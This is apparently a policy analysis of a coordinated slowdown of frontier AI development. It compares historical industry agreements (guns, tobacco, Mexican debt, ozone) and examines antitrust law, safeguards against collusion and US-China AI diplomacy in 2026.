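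In March 2000, Smith & Wesson, then the largest American gun maker, signed a gun safety agreement with the federal government and several states and cities, but none of its rivals followed. According to *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history by the advocacy group Smoking Gun, the company was facing more than 30 lawsuits over gun violence. Housing Secretary Andrew Cuomo, the main broker, had threatened another on behalf of about 3,200 public housing authorities. His staff called five manufacturers, and at first only Smith & Wesson's chief executive, Ed Shultz, agreed to talk. Glock joined in February but left within weeks. Its general counsel doubted that *smart guns*, which only an authorised person can fire, were technically possible.

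In its agreement with the government (full text in Law Insider, 2000), Smith & Wesson promised to supply locks with its guns and to spend 2% of its annual firearms revenue on developing smart guns. It would use the technology in new designs within 36 months, but would extend it to all its firearms only if the eight manufacturers and importers with the largest US sales agreed to do the same. If other manufacturers later accepted stricter terms, Smith & Wesson would match them, provided that it and those manufacturers together accounted for at least half of US handgun sales. HUD's summary, *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*, confirms both conditions.

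The eight-company condition was a minimum-participation clause that applied only to Smith & Wesson's promise to rebuild its existing designs. It worked as intended. The other large manufacturers never agreed, so the company never had to rebuild them. Its promises on locks, research spending and a code of conduct for dealers did not depend on what rivals did.

Three days after the signing, the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, called Smith & Wesson's deal "a futile act of craven self-interest" in NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000). Gun owners boycotted the company. Its spokesman said sales fell by roughly half, according to Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet* (2001), while Smoking Gun cites a fall of nearly 40% in a year. The company's British owner had paid over $100 million for it in 1987. In May 2001, it sold the company for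 $15 million to a buyer who also took on a $30 million debt.

The boycott was only one cause. The Los Angeles Times' *Start-Up Acquires Smith & Wesson* (2001) attributed the low price partly to the lawsuits, and reported that sales fell from a record $150 million in 1995 to about $50 million in 2000. If the boycott halved sales, they had already fallen by a third from their 1995 peak before the company signed.

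Some of the anger was about how the agreement would affect other companies' guns. The code required dealers to sell only firearms that met the agreement's design standards, without limiting this to Smith & Wesson's products. Read literally, it would have affected non-signatories through the shops that sold their guns. In April, Smith & Wesson published its own interpretation, under which dealers had to follow the terms only for Smith & Wesson products. This removed the agreement's main means of influencing non-signatories. The Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, called the settlement a sham in *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) and noted that the terms were mostly things the company already did.

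To reward the company with sales, Cuomo announced that he would direct housing authorities to prefer guns from signatories, and several mayors joined him in urging other cities to do the same. Law enforcement agencies bought more than a quarter of all firearms sold in the country, according to HUD (2000). But Smith & Wesson sold only about 10% of its handguns to them and about 75% to American consumers, according to Smith & Wesson's *Form 10-KSB* (2003). If the proportions were similar in 2000, losing 40% of its consumer sales would have cut the company's total sales by 30%, and its sales to law enforcement would have had to quadruple to make up for that.

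Smith & Wesson also got less legal relief than it was promised, and the companies that waited did better than it did. Fifteen cities had agreed to drop Smith & Wesson from their suits, but 14 months later only Boston had done so. The housing authorities never sued, so the companies that refused to sign escaped that lawsuit too. Cuomo later wrote that talks with the other manufacturers stopped because they could wait for the presidential election and would have legal immunity if George W. Bush won. Bush's administration abandoned the agreement, and in 2005 Congress gave the whole industry broad protection from lawsuits.

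An AI developer is less likely than Smith & Wesson to face a boycott for signing an agreement. Smith & Wesson's customers objected to the agreement itself, whereas businesses that rent AI models mostly care about quality and price. A pacing agreement would threaten a developer's sales by leaving it with a worse product than its rivals have. The political lesson applies more closely, because a developer that thinks the next president may drop an agreement has a reason to wait, particularly if the current president cannot deliver what he offers.

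### Cigarettes: payments that fall when outsiders gain sales

In the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, the attorneys general of 46 states gave up the states' claims against the four largest US tobacco companies. In return, the companies accepted limits on marketing and agreed to make yearly payments to the states. The attorneys general were both the brokers of the agreement and the companies' opponents in the dispute. Companies outside the settlement did not have to make these payments, so they could sell cigarettes more cheaply.

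The settlement stays in force when outsiders gain sales, but the signatories may pay less. The terms call this reduction the *non-participating manufacturer adjustment*, and it works in steps:

1. An independent auditor calculates what each company owes for the year. Three neutral arbitrators settle any disputes over the figures, according to Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019).
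2. The participants' combined market share is compared with their share in 1997. A loss of up to about two percentage points doesn't count.
3. The potential cut in payments is about three times any further loss.
4. An outside firm decides whether the settlement was a significant factor in the loss. If it was not, the companies pay in full.
5. A state that has passed and enforced a model law on non-participants is exempt from the cut.

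In *NPM Adjustment & Model Statute*, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids describes a further condition, based on 1997 sales, that it expected falling tobacco use to meet every year.

In 2003, for example, the participants had 91.64% of the market, 5.94 percentage points below a baseline of about 97.58%. The potential cut in their payments was therefore 17.83%, so a company that owed $100 million might have paid about $82 million. The table's figures come from *Tobacco Product Manufacturers Market Share and Potential NPM Adj Amounts* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2023).

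| Year of sales | Original signatories | Companies that joined later | Non-participants | Potential cut in payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 93.6% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 2.25% |
| 2003 | 83.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% | 17.83% |
| 2007 | 84.8% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 9.92% |
| 2010 | 83.5% | 9.9% | 6.6% | 12.55% |

Under the model law, a manufacturer must either join the settlement or pay a set amount into an *escrow account*, which holds the money in reserve, for each unit it sells in the state. Either way, the company has to set money aside for each cigarette, so it loses much of its price advantage. The attorney general can sue a company that neither joins nor pays, according to the Alaska Legislature's summary of the bill.

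Because of the exemption in the last step, a state that puts costs on non-participants keeps income it might otherwise lose. This gives the governments that brokered the settlement a continuing reason to protect the signatories from outside competition. The White House has no comparable stake in the 2026 AI accord.

The laws were meant to reduce non-participants' market share, which did fall after 2003, but the market figures alone cannot show that the laws caused the decline. The original signatories lost about ten percentage points of market share between 1999 and 2010, more than seven of them to companies that had joined the agreement later.

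The adjustments also caused long disputes, because each state's exemption depends on how well it enforced its law. The Maryland Attorney General's *Common Case Findings, State-Specific Findings for the State of Maryland* (2023) contains an arbitration award on adjustments for 2005 to 2007. Massachusetts and the companies negotiated a single settlement for disputes covering 2005 to 2023, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Massachusetts NPM Adjustment Settlement Agreement*. An earlier deal with a group of states gave Philip Morris USA a credit of about $450 million, according to an estimate in CSP Daily News' *Tobacco Cos. Forge Deal Over MSA Disputes*.

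A pacing agreement could copy the adjustment by shortening the signatories' waits as non-signatories caught up. But a cut in tobacco payments only moves money from the states to the companies, whereas a shorter wait would take away the safety the agreement was meant to provide. An arbitrator would also have to rule in days rather than years. And a state can count the cigarettes a company sells, but AI developers have no agreed unit on which a government could base a similar payment.

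The escrow law is a better model. Congress could let a developer choose between accepting the common wait and depositing money for each month it refuses. The deposit would have to be large enough to outweigh the value of moving ahead, and the law would be close to a mandatory wait for any developer that could not afford the deposit.

### Mexico's debt: more than 500 banks and a critical mass

In August 1982, Mexico could no longer make its debt payments. A default by Mexico and the other large Latin American borrowers would have bankrupted the Western banking sector, according to *The Debt Crisis of the 1980s* (2023). The banks as a group needed to keep lending so that Mexico could keep paying interest. But a small bank could try to get its own money out without endangering the rescue, and leave the others to lend more.

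The broker was the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. It usually estimated how much private banks would lend and built its own loan around that figure. But on 16 November its managing director, Jacques de Larosière, told a group of leading bankers in New York that he would not take Mexico's programme to the IMF's board until the banks had committed $5 billion of new loans for 1983. He wanted the commitments in writing by 15 December, eight days before the board was due to meet.

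*The Mexican Crisis*, an official IMF history, describes the bankers as shocked, but they had good reason to agree. Mexico owed them about $10 billion in interest in 1983 and had almost no chance of paying it without a rescue. If they lent $5 billion and received the interest, they would be about $5 billion better off than if Mexico paid nothing.

De Larosière wanted every bank to increase its lending to Mexico by 9%, which would have left a margin in case some refused. The large banks objected that small banks would leave if they knew they were expendable, and the two sides settled on 7%. If 7% from every bank raised about $5 billion, 9% would have raised the same amount without banks that held more than a fifth of the loans. The lower figure removed that margin, so the rescue needed all but the very smallest creditors.

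De Larosière and the banks also needed a rule for when the IMF could go ahead, because more than 500 banks could not all sign within a month. De Larosière proposed a *critical mass* of 95% of the money, the banks wanted about 70%, and they agreed on 90%, or $4.5 billion, by 23 December. On that day the signed pledges came to $4.32 billion, or 86%. De Larosière went ahead anyway because enough other agreements were nearly complete.

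Regulators did much of the work of persuading reluctant banks in their own countries. The Federal Reserve had promised not to criticise banks for making the new loans, and the IMF asked authorities in other creditor countries to encourage their banks to take part. Japanese banks, which had the second-largest exposure after American ones, had pledged very little by mid-January. They were willing to join, but feared that if they committed early, smaller American and European banks would leave them to carry the burden. They received reasonably firm assurances in February, once enough others had signed.

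The last seven of 526 banks signed on 15 March 1983. An unknown number of small creditors never did, and a few large banks lent extra to fill the gap. According to the history, the large banks could not credibly have threatened to shut the small creditors out of future loans, because lenders competed too strongly with each other.

The critical mass requirement worked partly because the banks did not know that the IMF would accept less than the agreed 90%. If they had known that 86% was enough, more of them might have held out. If a government relaxes an AI agreement's minimum in the same way, its next deadline may be harder to enforce.

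The comparison with Mexico's bank lenders fails mainly because the banks had already lent the money. A bank that refused to help still risked losing its earlier loans, whereas a developer that refuses to slow down keeps its models and moves ahead. A bank also kept most of its promise by making a loan that everyone could count, while a developer would have to keep its promise every day for months and repeat it for each new model. The IMF was also offering Mexico $3.75 billion as part of a rescue that the banks needed. No government now offers AI developers anything as important that it could withhold until enough of them agree to wait.

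### Ozone: two conditions and a ban on trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an agreement between states to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Each state had to restrict the companies in its territory. The United Nations Environment Programme helped governments negotiate the protocol.

The Montreal Protocol was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together they accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated global consumption in 1986, according to UNEP's *Article 16*. If the conditions were not met by then, it would take effect 90 days after they were. The treaty text from the British foreign ministry, FCDO (1990), defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Neither eleven countries that used few CFCs nor two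 or three of the largest users could bring the treaty into force on their own. Both conditions were met in time, according to a treaty note from the legal site Qanoon.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries that stay out. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, every party had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. The article also provided for later bans on products containing the chemicals and required parties to discourage exports of the technology for making them. A non-party could still make and use the chemicals, but it would lose customers abroad. Each new party closed another market to it, so staying out became more costly as membership grew.

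The trade ban exempted non-parties that could show the other countries they were obeying the limits, so countries faced it for using too many CFCs, not for failing to sign. An AI agreement could likewise exempt a developer that did not want to sign but observed the wait and let an evaluator confirm it.

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few firms to regulate. DuPont, an American company and the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would phase out production. A rule that also covered foreign producers protected DuPont from cheaper CFCs made abroad, and the company could hope to sell the replacements. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty limiting CFCs, the Montreal Protocol.

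AI developers have no replacement product to sell while they slow down. A trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's would also be harder to enforce for AI, since customs officers can stop a tank of chemicals but not a download of open-weight models. More importantly, a tonne of the same CFC does roughly the same damage whoever releases it, so countries with two-thirds of consumption were responsible for roughly two-thirds of the problem. By contrast, an agreement among AI developers with two-thirds of the industry's computing power may not slow the frontier at all if the leading developer stays out.

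### Numbers, visibility and power over outsiders

| Case | Who had to take part | How others could check | The broker's power over outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith & Wesson | Eight largest sellers, for one promise only | Inspect guns and dealers | Purchasing preferences and a lawsuit that never came |
| Tobacco settlement | No minimum; payments adjust to market share | Count cigarettes and payments | State laws that require escrow |
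| Mexican debt | Banks providing 90% of $5 billion | Count the money pledged | Pressure from national regulators |
| Montreal Protocol | Eleven ratifications and two-thirds of consumption | Compare production and trade figures | Bans on imports from non-parties |
| A joint wait by US developers | Up to five companies, depending on the delay | Examine how staff use a new model | Purchasing, export controls or a new law |

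A small number of companies does not guarantee an agreement. Cuomo needed only a few large gun makers and got one, while de Larosière needed several hundred banks and got nearly all of them. The banks stood to lose a great deal if the rescue failed, and their regulators could call them individually. The gun makers had reason to hope that refusing would do them no harm. In the three cases that worked, outsiders had more to lose by refusing than the gun makers did, though the four cases differ in too many other ways to prove that this was decisive.

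AI development compares worst with these industries on how easily outsiders can check compliance. An inspector could check a gun's lock, a pack of cigarettes, a bank transfer or a shipment of chemicals without seeing the company's plans for its next product. Checking that an AI developer is observing a waiting period requires knowing what its researchers are doing with the new model. The Smith & Wesson agreement came closest to providing this kind of access. It created a five-member oversight commission with staff entitled to inspect manufacturers and dealers, though they would mostly have examined objects and sales records.

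The US government has more power over American AI developers than Cuomo had over gun buyers. It can attach conditions to its purchases, and Congress can require non-signatories to pay or wait. The gun case suggests that purchasing alone would not be enough, because OpenAI or Google could refuse a federal contract and keep its other customers. A cost on all of a non-signatory's American sales, like the one tobacco laws impose on sales within each state, would be much harder to ignore.

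## Antitrust law and the government's power to permit a joint slowdown

Developers that join a slowdown need to know that doing so is legal before Congress penalises those that stay out. Joining may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

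### Why a joint slowdown looks like a cartel

Competitors that agree to produce less can usually charge more, so courts treat agreements to limit output much like agreements to fix prices. Antitrust law can also cover agreements to hold back improvements, which is what developers would do in a slowdown while they kept selling their existing models. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the largest American car makers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls.

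Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay. In the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They want an injunction and *treble damages*, three times the loss they can prove, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Their alleged loss is that a paid subscription is worth less if the model behind it improves more slowly, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026).

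The plaintiffs argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not claim that the companies invented the danger. Their evidence is public statements and press reports, and they treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' favourable replies as the acceptance. This evidence looks thin, because none of the replies committed a company to slow down by any particular amount, and endorsing a rival's idea is not a promise to act on it. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, gave the plaintiffs more useful evidence when he confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, though its value depends largely on what they were working on. No court appears to have ruled on the suit yet.

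### Safety as a defence

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, meaning that a court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. These include price-fixing and "naked" limits on output, which are limits that do not support a legitimate joint project. The choice of rule usually decides the case. In 1990, the Supreme Court applied the per se rule to lawyers in Washington who had refused to take on poor defendants until the city paid more, although higher pay might have got those defendants better lawyers.

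Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for one industry.

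Felstead sees some room for AI to be an exception. A court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that starts only when a model fails a test, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The harm to outsiders does little to distinguish AI from engineering, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The test is a better distinction, because the engineers banned bidding on every project, safe or not, whereas the pause would apply only to models with a demonstrated danger.

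The companies could also argue that safety is part of a product's quality. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, so a common standard could help them compare models and make the models more valuable. A court could count that as a benefit to competition. But the argument supports common tests much better than a joint delay, because a delay doesn't help anyone choose between products.

### Which terms carry the most risk

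No court has settled how these rules apply to AI safety agreements, so the grades below are estimates.

| Possible term | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety research | Low | Companies can pool methods and incident reports without changing their own plans |
| Common tests | Low to moderate | Each company still decides what to do about a result, but tests can reveal unreleased products or favour whoever designed them |
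| Common release conditions | Moderate to high | A failed test keeps a product off the market because rivals agreed that it should |
| Limits on compute | High | Companies restrict an input that largely determines what they can build |
| An agreed delay | Highest | Companies agree directly on when to improve their products |

Companies already do some of the safest activities on this list. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a trial in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and an information-sharing arrangement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Federal agencies announced in 2014 that a similar form of cooperation, sharing technical details of cyberattacks, would not usually raise antitrust problems, provided that companies did not also share prices or business plans.

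The risk also depends on how firmly companies commit. If each developer pauses on its own under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal pact carries the most risk. Felstead points out that commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause work better but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A minimum-participation clause has the same drawback because it puts in writing that each company will slow down only if the others do.

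### More signatories, more of the market

A higher participation threshold makes a slowdown more effective, but it also brings more of the market into the agreement. In most rule-of-reason cases, plaintiffs must show that the participants have enough market power to harm customers. Until 2024, federal guidelines offered a safety zone for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, though not for agreements that were illegal per se.

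In the earlier example, six developers have lags of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 months. Assuming their market shares, in the same order, are 30%, 25%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 5%, a two-month delay has its full effect only if the first two developers take part, and they hold 55% of the market. A three-month delay needs the first three, with 75%, and a six-month delay needs the first five, with 95%. Only a one-month delay avoids the problem, because the leader can wait that long without an agreement.

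A strong non-signatory would help the signatories in court, because customers could switch to it. But it would also keep advancing frontier AI, so the signatories could hardly argue that their agreement left competition intact without admitting that it achieved little. They might do better by arguing that the relevant market includes cheap open-weight models, which would lower every company's market share.

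### Legal routes to a slowdown

The easiest protection to get is a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they describe. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, can issue advisory opinions. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. In September 2026, the department was reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety.

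In a poll of antitrust experts for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common answer was that companies need no exemption but would benefit from guidance of this kind. One respondent preferred guidance partly because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Another warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition. However, a guidance letter states only what one agency intends to do. A court may find it persuasive, but it can't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

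The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the venture notifies the government. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection. A shared safety laboratory could fit the act well, but the act's definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a pacing agreement would.

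Companies need an exemption from Congress to block private lawsuits altogether. Amodei publicly asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The companies seem to have sought more in private. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Regulators can interpret an exemption but cannot create one. No bill or waiver appears to have followed by early December.

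Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might protect a joint slowdown from antitrust claims. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against those claims. The government used it during the Covid pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. A president could argue that preventing attacks by uncontrolled AI is national defence. But Congress wrote the act mainly to help industry produce more, so a court might doubt that it covers an agreement to slow development.

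A government mandate would remove most of the antitrust difficulty. If a statute or regulation required every frontier developer to wait 90 days, each company could comply without agreeing on anything with its rivals. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The antitrust advantage of a mandate is also a reason for Amodei's move from coordination in his first essay to legislation in his second. Companies can safely lobby for such a law together, because courts generally protect joint petitions to the government, and the *Buist* plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

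States can also displace competition, within limits, if a state law clearly adopts that policy and state officials actively supervise the companies. The joint statement by five state legislators asking for a negotiated pacing framework does neither. A New York or California law might do both, but it would probably face challenges over its effect on other states.

A *consent decree*, a settlement of a government lawsuit that a judge approves, is a poor fit for a slowdown. The government would first have to accuse the companies of breaking the law, and the decree's terms should remedy that violation. The 1969 case against the car makers ended in a decree, but it forbade them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls. Separate settlements between the FTC and each company would be more promising. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that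 the FTC is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. If it found violations, it could require similar tests or waits before release in each settlement. The companies would then have the same obligations without having promised one another anything.

### Why official encouragement is not enough

A president can bring competitors together, but his approval does not exempt their agreement from the Sherman Act. In the 1930s, major oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and they later argued in court that federal officials had known of the scheme and gone along with it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that, even if true, this would not have given the companies immunity, because Congress had set out a procedure for approving such schemes and they had not used it.

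The same reasoning would apply if the companies treated the White House accord's regular meetings as the waiver Amodei asked for. The Trump administration is unlikely to sue companies for attending meetings the president endorsed, but customers and states could still sue if the talks moved from safety standards to delays. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue for damages, which is longer than the rest of Trump's term.

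The companies also can't count on sympathy from officials. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC and is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Lina Khan, who led the FTC under Biden, responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that existing laws cover dangerous products and have no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, Biden's antitrust chief at the Justice Department, argued that legitimate work on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Since officials from rival administrations agree on this, a change of president may not help the companies much.

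### The position in the European Union

An American exemption would not protect the companies from EU competition law. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

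The treaty allows agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, if they restrict no more than necessary and do not eliminate competition. The last condition would be hard to meet if the slowdown included every leading developer. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, which is roughly why Constantin says that there is nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver. The Commission can still offer informal reassurance, as it did to medicine makers during the pandemic.

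### The charge that pacing protects incumbents

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the leading developers want to spend less on the race. Training each new model is very expensive, and a joint slowdown would let them cut investment without fear that a competitor would overtake them. New rules would also burden start-ups that can't afford to comply. The article compares Amodei's waiver to the National Recovery Administration, through which the US government let industries organise themselves into cartels during the Depression.

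It also compares embedded evaluators to the published railway rates of the nineteenth century, which stopped members of railway cartels from secretly undercutting one another. An inspector who can prove that nobody is cheating makes an agreement more stable, whether its purpose is safety or profit. So the public cannot infer the companies' motives from good verification, even though a pacing agreement badly needs it.

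The argument that Anthropic would gain financially from a slowdown is weaker, because it has already committed to buying so much computing power that a slowdown would not quickly reduce its largest costs. It might still profit if it could use the spare chips to serve more customers while keeping its prices high, and a regulator could watch for that.

Other critics disagree about the remedy. Sacks said a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues, and he expects models to wait for approval while China moves ahead (Fortune, 2026). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they offer a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic,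 and that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them. A strictly enforced statute would address much of Karpf's objection but strengthen Sacks's.

Amodei has replied that the rules he supports spare smaller companies. In an August post that appears to be his, archived by The Code, he wrote that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would restrain only the very best models and let developers that were catching up continue. He argued that this would hurt the frontier developers' business and help their challengers, including makers of open-weight models.

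If the rules turn out that way, this reply is a good answer to the charge of entrenching incumbents. But the slowdown would be less effective, because close challengers would not have to wait. Amodei could fix that by extending the wait to any challenger that reaches the frontier, though the challenger would then have to stop just when it was about to overtake. The reply also does little to answer the *Buist* plaintiffs, who would still get slower improvements from the companies they pay.

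Another reply, from Altman, is that OpenAI can start its safety work without an exemption. Kanter's view supports him on shared research and security. So does *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, in which Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Altman's argument doesn't cover an agreed delay, and the plaintiffs already cite his remark as proof of intent, because he went ahead after Amodei had publicly raised the antitrust problem. In November, Altman and Brockman were more careful, writing that developers should keep competing while they adopt common standards, according to Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza*.

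Felstead agrees with the critics that agreements among competitors deserve suspicion and that AI companies should not get a general antitrust exemption. He would instead create a narrow mechanism for safety coordination, with conditions to keep it from becoming cover for ordinary collusion.

### Safeguards against misuse

The Defense Production Act already contains several such conditions. Under section 708, a federal official chairs the meetings, the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not achieve the same purpose, and an agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. A law on pacing could copy these terms.

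A government chair can stop executives from drifting into talk about prices or customers. This helps only if the chair is independent of the companies, which critics who point to the industry's political donations will doubt. The chair should come from an antitrust agency and have the power to end a meeting. The government could also choose the evaluators. The American Conservative's article complains that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

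Published minutes would let customers and smaller rivals see what the companies had agreed. But full minutes could make collusion easier, much as the published railway rates did. If Google learned from the minutes that OpenAI's next model was five months away, it could safely delay its own or raise its prices. The minutes should therefore record decisions and reasons, and the evaluator should keep release plans and test results confidential.

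Limiting the scope of an agreement is the most useful safeguard, but also the hardest to apply to a slowdown. A rule can easily forbid companies to discuss prices, wages and customers, but not release timing if the purpose is to agree on a delay. An outside body could reduce the problem by setting the length of the delay, so that the companies never negotiate it.

An expiry date forces the government to reconsider an agreement that has stopped helping. It could also start a rush, because each company would prepare its next model for the day the restriction ended. Five years is probably too long for an industry whose leading developers change so quickly. A one-year permission, with renewal decided several months before it ended, would give the companies time to plan without protecting them for long.

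Open entry means that any developer can join on the same terms, which makes it harder for the founders to use the agreement to exclude competitors. Even then, a start-up might be unable to join if it had to pay for the same team of evaluators as Google, so fees should rise with a company's size. Joining should also be optional for companies far behind the frontier.

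## Bringing in developers from other countries

Even an agreement open to every American developer would leave out DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other Chinese companies, which answer to a different government. Bringing them in requires the two governments to agree and each to make its own companies comply. A failure at either level can undo the agreement. If China enforced a 90-day wait on all its developers but the United States did not enforce it on one of its own, that developer could keep advancing the frontier.

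### Binding companies at home

Even modest promises run into this problem. In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. The United States was still building its reporting system that autumn.

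A promise to slow down would be much harder to carry out. Trump would probably need a statute to make OpenAI slow down. China has already turned industry promises into binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, but American officials would struggle to confirm that it was enforcing a slowdown.

Both governments also have trouble bringing the right people together. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who know most about testing models often lack authority, and those with authority cannot evaluate the models. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts, partly because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled.

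### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The agreement was likely to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue*.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's text, published as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has almost the same terms but calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but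 they did not say when it would start, which incidents it would cover or what they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). This exchange could help a later agreement on pace, because a limit based on capability needs tests that both governments trust.

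Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the result differently. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the Chinese account, Xi called for the countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). China's foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

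No written statement from the meeting contains the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The understanding may be a real agreement that China prefers not to publicise, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound more definite than it was. Neither government appears to have reported a separate session of the dialogue by early December. The presidents' next chance to talk is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend (Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)).

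### From narrow bans to a full slowdown

None of this restricts how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei ranks possible international agreements from narrow bans to a full slowdown, and the military understanding belongs near the narrow end. It resembles Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

A military ban is easier partly because governments command their own armed forces and don't have to bind private companies. It also lets both countries keep their places in the AI race, whereas a slowdown would require both governments to restrain companies they want to succeed.

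British prime minister Andy Burnham wants a global pact on human control of AI, which is harder to place in this ranking. Xi has also endorsed human control, but the phrase could mean anything from a rule about missiles to a limit on superintelligence. Britain helped broker the Seoul commitments and could convene governments again, but American and Chinese authorities would have to bind most of the companies that matter.

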